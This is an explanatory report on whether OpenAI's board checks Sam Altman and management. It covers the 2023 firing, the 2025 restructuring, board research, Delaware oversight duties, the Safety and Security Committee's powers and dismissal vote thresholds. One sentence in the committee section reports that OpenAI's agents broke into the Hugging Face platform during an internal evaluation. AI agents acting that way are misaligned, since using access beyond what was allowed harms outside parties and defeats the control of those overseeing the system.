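# Does OpenAI's Board Act as an Independent Check on Management?

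## What is OpenAI's board, and why was it rebuilt?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit controls it, and the nonprofit's board of directors has final authority over it, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, the directors at the time (the 2023 board) dismissed him. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, has chaired the board formed after Altman's return (the rebuilt board), which has grown to eleven members. People inside and outside OpenAI disagree about whether these directors constrain Altman and his managers or mostly approve what the managers propose.

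### A board that does not answer to investors

A board of directors is a small group that supervises the people who run a corporation day to day. It hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on large decisions such as a sale of the company. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms that buy shares in a young technology company usually ask for board seats to protect their money. Because these firms often hold most of the votes, the directors end up answering to them. Such a board is a real check on the chief executive, but it serves investors who want a return.

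OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people can do, benefits all of humanity. Altman told an interviewer that month that they chose the nonprofit form partly because it has no investors. Fan and Nguyen quote him as saying, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders."

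Donations did not cover the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. An essay for Lawfare describes the nonprofit board as the guarantor of this arrangement, in which the directors controlled the nonprofit, the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and the subsidiary had a legal duty to uphold the mission. Investors got no board seat, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and OpenAI's charter gave the directors the job of representing "humanity". Even Microsoft, which pledged $13 billion, had no vote on the board.

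In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain the reasoning behind a nonprofit board like OpenAI's. An AI developer's mistakes can hurt people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Yet under American corporate law, especially Delaware's, directors are supposed to favour shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict, although courts leave them a good deal of leeway. Writing a public purpose into the company's charter changes little, because managers can recite the purpose and pursue profit anyway. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think it matters more who chooses the directors. Shareholders did not elect the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit and could not sue them for breach of duty, and sitting directors picked their own successors. The board was therefore free, at least on paper, to turn down a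 profitable product because it was dangerous.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledge that the same freedom is also a risk, because few people can correct directors who are incompetent, serve themselves or misunderstand the mission. The nearest precedent is the charitable foundation that owns a business, a common form in Denmark. Most studies find that such businesses do about as well financially as ordinary ones, and the thinner evidence on their social conduct is also favourable. It is unclear how far these findings apply to a company that has to keep raising billions of dollars from outsiders.

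### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders who held no OpenAI equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. Three earlier directors had left that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

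On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders cast those votes. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which kept them from doing their job. They gave no other reason and no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

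Toner gave more detail six months later. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she told an interviewer that the four directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. She also denied that a dispute over AI safety was behind the vote. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* summarises an interview in which she said the aim was to make the organisation better able to achieve its mission. In November 2023, though, staff and investors had only one vague sentence explaining the removal of a chief executive most of them wanted to keep.

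By Saturday the directors, under pressure from investors and employees, were reportedly already discussing Altman's return. A share sale that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion was in doubt. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

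On Monday the staff published a letter. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from about 700 employees, and Fortune (2023) put the number at 700 two days later. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on the board. Taylor has chaired the rebuilt board from the start. That Altman's supporters had asked for him doesn't mean he is loyal to Altman.

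The employees' threat to quit was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, according to the letter. Microsoft also had the money and the computers to continue the work, and part of its investment in OpenAI had taken the form of cloud computing. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept full legal control of an organisation with few employees left.

Toner was apparently willing to contemplate OpenAI's collapse. According to The Decoder's summary, she said during the crisis that it could be "consistent with the mission", a remark she later explained as a response to intimidation by an OpenAI lawyer. A director of an ordinary company could hardly take that position, but it is coherent for a director whose duty is to humanity and not to investors. Nearly everyone whose work the directors depended on rejected it, however, and OpenAI's structure gave the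 directors no way to persuade those people.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under an initial board of three: Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only holdover from the old board. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat at that stage. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains the messages Altman and Taylor then sent to staff. Altman thanked Microsoft's executives, who had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the return had failed. Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, a place it gave up in July 2024. He also promised a larger board, stronger governance and an independent review of what had happened.

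The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or finances. The review found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than finding that they were wrong to remove him. Altman rejoined the board on the basis of these findings. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain why trust was lost.

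### The Foundation and the company

The board that Altman rejoined headed the 2019 structure, which OpenAI replaced on 28 October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Two legal entities have mattered since then.

The OpenAI Foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name. OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the AI systems, is a public benefit corporation, a company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two have the same mission. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through its exclusive right to appoint directors and replace them at any time, not through the size of its shareholding.

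Those rights matter a good deal. A year before the change, when press reports suggested that OpenAI might abandon its nonprofit form, McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned that public benefit status alone would be "a fig leaf". The nonprofit stayed in control. If they are right about benefit corporations, any protection the structure gives the mission has to come from the Foundation's directors and their willingness to use their powers.

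Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Zico Kolter, are directors only of the nonprofit and have no vote on the company's board. The Foundation's board has added several members since 2024, most recently two bank chief executives in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*) and Christiano that September.

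OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment published a year after the deal, calls it a "structural conflict of interest" because the same people must put the mission first as Foundation directors while the company gives them strong reasons to seek a higher valuation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also judges that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, though the overlap in membership cannot establish that they do.

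Kolter and Christiano both serve on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board that Kolter chairs. The SSC oversees safety and security practices at both the Foundation and the company, and can require the company to halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but still counts this authority as a critical responsibility that the nonprofit kept, because directors deciding such matters are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests.

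### What people concluded from 2023

Nobody seriously disputes that the 2023 board had the right to dismiss Altman, but the directors could not make the dismissal last. Commentators have drawn nearly opposite lessons from that.

Some thought the guardians of the mission were too weak. A Lawfare essay from late 2024 treats the episode as the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board model and calls for overseers who are better insulated from the profit motive and the company's own hierarchy. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, accepts that guardians may do too little but argues that they may also do too much. It warns that guardians who don't answer to investors or share in the gains can damage both the firm and its mission, and uses OpenAI as one of its examples. The article suggests that this danger can explain why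 Anthropic, a rival AI company, allows a large enough majority of investors to remove its guardians.

The events fit both readings. The directors went far enough to put the company at risk and then could not sustain their decision. Under either reading, the rebuilt board faces much the same problem. Its threat to dismiss Altman is credible only if he believes that the staff, Microsoft and the other investors would accept a dismissal, and he has already survived one with the support of more than nine in ten employees. Still, 2023 was a poor test of what a board can do. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without warning the people whose support they would need. A board that built its case first and explained it in public might fare better, but no OpenAI board has tried this.

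OpenAI's leaders say the problem is resolved. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 structure, claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When Christiano joined in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Taylor said the appointment would strengthen the board's oversight. By then, the leaders were considering a stock market listing in 2027, which gave them a strong reason to present the board as sound.

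Toner and McCauley have an interest too, since they lost their seats in the dispute. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to keep the company aligned with the public good (Anderson, 2024, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). They said accountability broke down under pressure to make a profit, and they called for external regulation.

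## How can outsiders tell whether a board constrains a chief executive?

A board constrains a chief executive when he acts differently than he would have without it, and outsiders seldom learn what he would have done. A board's structure only makes constraint possible. Yet when OpenAI praises its governance, it mostly describes structure, such as the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. Many critics also argue from structure, or from the five days in 2023 when the board fired Sam Altman and then agreed to his return.

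Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (2008) that academics would most like to compare how boards behave, but they too can rarely watch boards at work. Most studies therefore compare visible features, such as the share of directors from outside the company, on the assumption that boards with different features also behave differently.

### Five tests of a board

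| Test | Evidence for the board | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Directors can dismiss the chief executive or halt a product without management's consent, and staff and investors would go along | The power exists on paper, but using it would wreck the company |
| Information that does not come only from management | Auditors, outside experts or employees report to directors directly | Directors hear of problems from managers, or read about them in the press |
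| Freedom from conflicting interests | No director's money, career or friendships depend on the chief executive or the company's valuation | Directors invest in the company or its business partners, or owe their positions to the chief executive |
| Staff and time | Directors have their own lawyers and technical advisers, and meet often | Managers write all the papers, and directors have full-time jobs elsewhere |
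| A record of using the power | Management objected and the directors got their way | Management objected and the directors gave in, or they knew of a serious problem and did nothing |

A board could have power, information, resources and no conflicts of interest, and still approve everything management proposes. The only direct evidence that it constrains a chief executive is its record of decisions that management resisted. If directors adopt a safety policy that the chief executive already wanted, they may have done good work, but they haven't constrained him.

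The 2023 board dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Smaller powers therefore matter, because a board that can hold back one product or one budget can disagree with a chief executive without putting the whole company at risk.

Conflicts of interest are harder to judge, because a director can depend on the people who run a company without working for it or owning its shares. Adams and colleagues note that some researchers separate independent outsiders from "gray" directors, who have reported social or professional ties to the chief executive. Courts also consider such ties. In a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, summarised in Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court found reason to doubt the independence of a director who had spent decades at the company and been promoted by the family behind it. A local fundraising campaign had also led to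 a building named after him.

Still, a director without ties is not necessarily better. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, reviewed the research and found no relation between a board's composition and the company's performance. Boards with different compositions did make different decisions about replacing the chief executive, buying other companies and setting executives' pay. Managers have a personal stake in all of these decisions, so directors' ties are worth counting, though they can't show on their own whether a board constrains the chief executive.

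Adams and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a board to detect managers' wrongdoing by itself. A board depends on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists for information. For a company that builds AI models, the equivalent sources would include outside safety evaluators and employees who can contact a director without going through their managers.

### Why a run of approvals proves little

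Boards settle most disputes before anyone votes. A chief executive who expects a refusal can sound out the directors and then shrink the proposal, postpone it or drop it. The minutes will show unanimous approval, just as they would if the board never questioned anything. For instance, if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked managers to delay a model and they agreed, the public might see only a later launch date.

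*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses board minutes, which most researchers cannot get, from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The sample, described in an earlier version of the paper (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), covers one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and includes 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions and updates. Schwartz-Ziv read all the minutes and recorded, for each item, whether the directors followed the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative of their own.

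The directors voted against the chief executive, wholly or in part, on about 2.4% of decisions (0.9% wholly and 1.5% partly), and on only 1% of business matters. Management gave them a single option in 99% of cases. But they asked for further information or a later update on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%, usually by changing details but sometimes by working out a policy of their own. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive. Requests for information ranged from 1% of items at one company to 21% at another, so such requests may distinguish an alert board from a passive one better than votes do.

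A short record with no public refusals is only weak evidence that a board is passive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an alert board refuses one proposal in forty, and each decision is independent of the others. It would approve twenty in a row about 60% of the time, while a passive board, which never refuses, would always do so. Twenty straight approvals are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from a passive board as from an alert one. An unbroken run of approvals on decisions known to be contentious would be stronger evidence, because an alert board should refuse those more often.

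The votes at two of the companies don't show how far the directors constrained the chief executive. Both boards thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board made its chief executive draw up another with deep cuts. The other approved the original budget after its chief executive said he saw the directors' intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. Altman could give the same reply with unusual force, because the last board to declare no confidence in him lost the dispute that followed.

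Dismissals can be just as hard to see. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and boards forced out at least two of them in departures that looked voluntary. In one case, the company's operating figures were so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the directors. Some directors told him more than once that he was no longer the right person for the job, and he found a position elsewhere. The public announcement thanked him for his contribution.

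The sample is small and unusual. Government ministers choose these companies' directors, who earn at most a few hundred dollars a meeting. The law bars the chief executive from the board, whereas Altman sits on OpenAI's. The minutes also omit what directors and managers said to each other outside board meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. But they note that earlier interview studies of large listed companies also found directors reluctant to confront the chief executive.

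Better evidence of constraint would come from before a vote, such as an early draft that directors sent back, a decision they postponed until they had an answer, or testimony about who objected to what. Outsiders would still have to show that the directors caused the change, because OpenAI's managers also deal with attorneys general, investors and their own staff, any of whom might have forced the same concession.

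### Bargaining over who sits on the board

Chief executives usually have some say in who joins the board that supervises them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how such a board can still supervise effectively. They treat its independence as the result of a bargain between the existing directors and the chief executive. Their model has five steps, in which "the board" means every director except the chief executive:

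1. The company operates for a while, and the board uses the results to revise its opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. The board replaces him, or keeps him and bargains with him over his pay and the make-up of the board.
3. The board decides whether to pay for more evidence of his ability, which in practice might mean a close review of his work. The more independent the board, the more willing it is to pay.
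4. If that evidence is bad enough, the board replaces him.
5. The company earns its final profit, which tends to be higher if the person in charge is abler.

The chief executive values his job in ways that no contract could make up for if he lost it. A further review can only put the job at risk, so he prefers directors who are less inclined to carry one out. If his results have been good, he is hard to replace and can ask for more money, friendlier directors or both.

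Directors give way more easily on independence than on salary. Each extra dollar of salary costs the company a full dollar. But the directors believe their board is already about as independent as it should be, and a small departure $d$ from the best level of independence does harm proportional only to $d^2$, which is tiny. A successful chief executive therefore ends up with a less independent board, while an unsuccessful one is likely to lose his job.

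The evidence mostly supports this account. According to Adams and colleagues, Boone and colleagues found that boards were less independent at companies whose chief executives had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers also found that stronger chief executives had fewer outside directors on their boards, but length of service did not fit the pattern in their data.

On this reasoning, the rebuilt board started from a weak position. In the model, a chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible successors, and in November 2023 any successor to Altman risked having almost no staff. Yet Altman returned without a board seat and faced an outside investigation, which suggests that he did not get everything he wanted. The model is also hard to apply to OpenAI because it measures ability by profit. A chief executive who raised revenue quickly while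 neglecting the mission would gain bargaining power, and could use it to get directors less likely to look into the neglect. Knowing how each director joined the board is therefore useful, although it can't show that a director is compliant.

### What a chief executive tells a friendly board

A less independent board may have an advantage. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that a chief executive will tell such a board more. Directors advise the chief executive as well as supervise him, and they depend on him for much of what they know about the company. Sharing what he knows gets him better advice but also makes it easier for them to overrule him.

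In their model, a company has to choose a project. The chief executive's preferred project differs from the best one for shareholders by an amount $g$, and he gets a private benefit $b$ from making the choice himself. The board decides how closely to supervise him, which sets the probability that it makes the decision itself. If it doesn't, he decides after hearing its advice.

Let $I$ be the board's independence, from 0 to 1. Let $V_0$ be the uncertainty about the best project if the chief executive keeps his information to himself, and $V$ the smaller uncertainty that remains if he shares it and hears the directors' advice. A board without his information takes over with probability $Ig^2$. A board that has it takes over with probability $I(g^2+V)$, because an informed board has more to gain from intervening. Sharing therefore raises his risk of losing control by $IV$, and he shares only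 if

$$(V_0 - V) + IV(V - b) \ge 0.$$

His gain from better advice is $V_0 - V$. The other term is the price of being overruled more often: he loses $b$, less a partial consolation of $V$ because an informed board at least chooses well. If he values control enough for $b$ to exceed $V$, there is a limit to how independent the board can be before he stops talking to it:

$$I' = \frac{V_0 - V}{V(b - V)}.$$

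Beyond that limit he shares nothing, and the limit falls as $b$ rises.

Whether a friendly board is better for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If he cares little, he will share information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders should have one. If he cares more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough that he keeps sharing information. If he cares a great deal, he would share information only with a very weak board, so shareholders are better off with a fully independent one, provided that directors have a reasonable chance of learning what they need without him.

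Toner's complaint about Altman only partly fits this model. Most of the directors who dismissed him were outsiders, but the chief executive in the model can only withhold information, and Toner accused Altman of lying. Adams and Ferreira also assume that directors can't effectively punish a chief executive for keeping quiet. A real board can make disclosure a condition of the job, if the chief executive believes the board would enforce it.

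Another remedy is to separate supervision from advice. Several European countries do this with two boards, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that audit committees partly do the same in America. The SSC resembles such a committee, at least on paper. Its chair does not sit on the company's board, so he can ask for bad news about safety without also being one of the directors Altman consults on business strategy.

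To judge whether a board is well informed, outsiders need to know what its directors asked for and whether they waited for an answer, because a board can approve management's proposal with or without checking it. Two of the boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study voted on costly early retirement plans. At one company, the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received detailed costs but still wanted to know who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

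### How much the law demands

Delaware law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. One of these is the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for overseeing serious legal and compliance risks, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton. Directors can break the duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

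Carelessness alone does not make directors liable for failing to oversee a company. Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)* cites *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), in which the Delaware Supreme Court required bad faith and treated a breach of the oversight duty as disloyalty to the company. The 1996 *Caremark* opinion called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (2022) attributes this partly to judges' reluctance to scare qualified people away from serving on boards.

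If the shareholder's allegations were true, Blue Bell's directors fell below even this standard. The company's ice cream had repeatedly tested positive for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The board had no food safety committee and no schedule for safety reports, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the tests. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's lawsuit proceed because directors must at least "try" to monitor such a risk.

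Boeing's directors did much more, and won their case. After a door plug came off one of the company's jets in flight in January 2024, shareholders sued, claiming that the board had ignored warnings about manufacturing. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a corporate lawyers' blog, the shareholders treated nearly every update to the board about manufacturing risk as a warning the board had ignored. The judge refused to count thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. She also held that a warning must closely resemble the harm that follows, and many of the alleged warnings did not.

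Directors can satisfy the Caremark duty without ever overruling a manager, as long as they set up a reporting system and pay attention to it in good faith. A court's finding that OpenAI's directors had breached this duty would be strong evidence that they had failed to constrain the chief executive, but the absence of such a finding is almost no evidence that they succeeded.

The duty encourages boards to leave evidence. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises them to assign responsibility for critical risks, make sure problems reach the directors, and keep records as events happen. Shareholders can request such records before they sue. Judges face much the same problem as other outsiders because, as *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) explains, these cases usually depend on what a court can infer about directors' state of mind from external evidence. Much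 of the testimony about OpenAI's board comes instead from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change of form, which went to trial in April and May 2026.

The duty also leaves a gap for a board with OpenAI's mission. Debevoise reads the Boeing decision as requiring warnings that clearly signal illegality or coming damage to the corporation. A model that endangered the public without breaking the law or hurting OpenAI might not produce such a warning.

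## What can the board legally do to stop management or remove the chief executive?

The Caremark duty requires directors to pay attention, but it gives them no particular power to stop anything. OpenAI's directors get their powers from its corporate charters and bylaws. Since October 2025, those documents have also had to match promises OpenAI made so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its restructuring. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms of a matching statement from Delaware.

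These restructuring agreements reduce the nonprofit's power. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, the nonprofit used to control the business at the management level, so it could in principle overrule any decision. Now the company's own board runs it, and the nonprofit can step in only in certain ways.

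The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, also no longer has a separate say over AGI. In 2023, Altman told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could decide not to sell it.

### Who appoints and removes the company's directors

The Foundation holds all of the company's Class N common stock, which gives it the exclusive right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds the shares, which only its board can decide to give up.

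Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain cites the company's certificate of incorporation, under which a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine. The Foundation fills the empty seats, so investors can remove a director but cannot choose the replacement.

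If each share carries one vote, opponents of a director would also need 66.7% of the total, which is about nine in ten of the shares outside the Foundation's 26%. If the Foundation does not support them, Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could defeat the attempt by not voting. The Foundation could not defeat it alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes.

Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That looks difficult on these numbers. Its stronger objection is that the two boards overlap, so the Foundation's directors would largely be disciplining themselves. If most of them sided with the company, Class N stock would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence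 against a hostile takeover by Musk, a purpose those rights could serve without constraining Altman.

### What needs the Foundation's written approval

The California memorandum lists six things that the company cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

1. Amend its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amend the article of its charter that states the mission.
3. Agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", which usually means a merger or a sale of the whole company.
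4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Issue or create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock.
6. Change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

All six items on the list protect the mission or the Foundation's control. None concerns an ordinary budget, a product launch, a loan or a contract for computing power. Managers who wanted to commit OpenAI to an enormous data centre project might need a vote of the company's board, but they would need one from the Foundation only if the deal involved something on the list.

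The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the attorney general time to object but no power to veto the change. The Foundation must pay the reasonable costs of experts who help the attorney general, and disputes over the memorandum go to a San Francisco court.

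### Safety and security decisions

On "safety and security issues", the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and disregard the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". Directors deciding whether to delay a risky model therefore cannot legally consider the sales the company would lose. On other matters, they balance profit against the public purpose. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where commerce and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

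The rule limits directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director who wants to release a model can argue that useful AI tools benefit humanity, which is close to how OpenAI has described its mission to the US government. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's doubts about benefit corporations still partly apply.

The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI makes the rule harder to apply. According to OpenAI, the Foundation holds a warrant that will bring it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. A richer Foundation can pay for more charity, so a director might claim that a higher share price serves the mission. The ban on considering stockholders' interests seems to forbid that reasoning, since the Foundation is a stockholder. Not For Private Gain still warns that the warrant could bias safety decisions towards speed.

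Enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says that, under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC, the Foundation's safety committee, allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

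The SSC has the most direct power over management. It belongs to the Foundation, which is a separate corporation from the company, so the California Attorney General had OpenAI promise a contract between the two. The contract must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

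On paper, a majority of a small committee can hold back OpenAI's most valuable product without asking Altman or the company's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested delays. But as of September 2026, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, did not mention the committee's power to halt releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI had last updated the policy in April 2025, before the restructuring.

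It is less clear whether the SSC could stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and "mitigation measures" could include a pause in training. But the memorandum only mentions stopping a release. This matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

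The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. This should stop the directors from keeping a safety problem to themselves. It doesn't help if managers tell neither board, because the memorandum entitles the chair only to what the directors receive.

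The agreements also required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. A copy of OpenAI's announcement on Longterm Wiki indicates that this person would also have no vote on the company's board. California's version requires "at least one current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a company seat. OpenAI instead recruited Paul Christiano from outside, so no existing director gave up a seat. Delaware's version requires only that there be two such directors, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI, counts Christiano's appointment as meeting the requirement.

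### What OpenAI has not published

Outsiders cannot say exactly how far the SSC's authority extends, because the main documents are secret. The Foundation's board defined that authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the consent, and it was still asking in September 2026.

The contract between the Foundation and the company is also unpublished, though OpenAI had to give California's attorney general a copy. By September 2026, OpenAI had not revealed anything about the approval right, including whether it was still in force.

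OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as "safety and security" either. The memorandum's partial definition is circular, because the term includes everything the SSC decides in its official role, which is to decide matters of safety and security. A model that could help someone build a weapon is presumably covered. A contract with the Pentagon is harder to classify, and Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed the one that OpenAI signed. If managers decide which questions count as safety questions, they can keep some from reaching the committee.

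Another unpublished contract, the Support and Services Agreement, requires the company to provide the Foundation with staff, models and other help without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, this lets the directors demand technical help even if management is unwilling to provide it. According to the memorandum, nobody can end this agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The memorandum includes no such protection for the SSC's contract, although OpenAI must send the attorney general any material amendment and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

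### The votes needed to dismiss Altman

The rule on dismissing the chief executive is in the company's bylaws, not the restructuring agreements. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to vote for dismissal. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter item describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk in *Musk v. Altman*. Because this is a second-hand account of one side's evidence, the bylaws' exact wording could change some of what follows.

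Altman is the only one of the company's nine directors who works for OpenAI, which leaves eight who can vote on his dismissal. Dismissing him takes two-thirds of those eight, or six votes, while a simple majority would be five.

The company's board had eight members in October 2025, and Larry Summers resigned from it the following month. The table assumes that the bylaws count all directors in office, not just those who attend the meeting.

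| Period | Nonemployee directors of the company | Votes needed at two-thirds | Simple majority of the same directors | Votes needed under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 of 9 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 of 8 |
| Since September 2026 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 of 11 |

In the first half of 2026, the two-thirds rule required four votes, the same number as a simple majority of the same directors. It now requires six, as the old rule would, but a different set of directors can cast them. Under the old rule, Altman could vote for himself and would need the support of five of the other ten Foundation directors to keep his job. Now he has no vote, but he needs the support of only three of the eight directors who do.

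The new rule also excludes Kolter and Christiano, who are not on the company's board. The two directors whose role is most clearly to put safety first therefore cannot vote on dismissing the chief executive.

The new rule does not always protect Altman, though. In 2023 the three outside directors needed the vote of an employee, Ilya Sutskever, to dismiss Altman. Under the present rule, any two of the three could have dismissed him. The two-thirds requirement makes dismissal harder, but excluding employees from the vote can make it easier if managers hold several seats. Altman is now the only manager on the board, so the exclusion removes only his own vote.

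### Replacing directors to get round the threshold

The Foundation may be able to avoid the two-thirds rule by changing who sits on the company's board. If five of the eight nonemployee directors wanted to dismiss Altman and three refused, the five would fall short of two-thirds. On the Foundation's board, however, those five could join Kolter and Christiano to form a majority of seven out of eleven.

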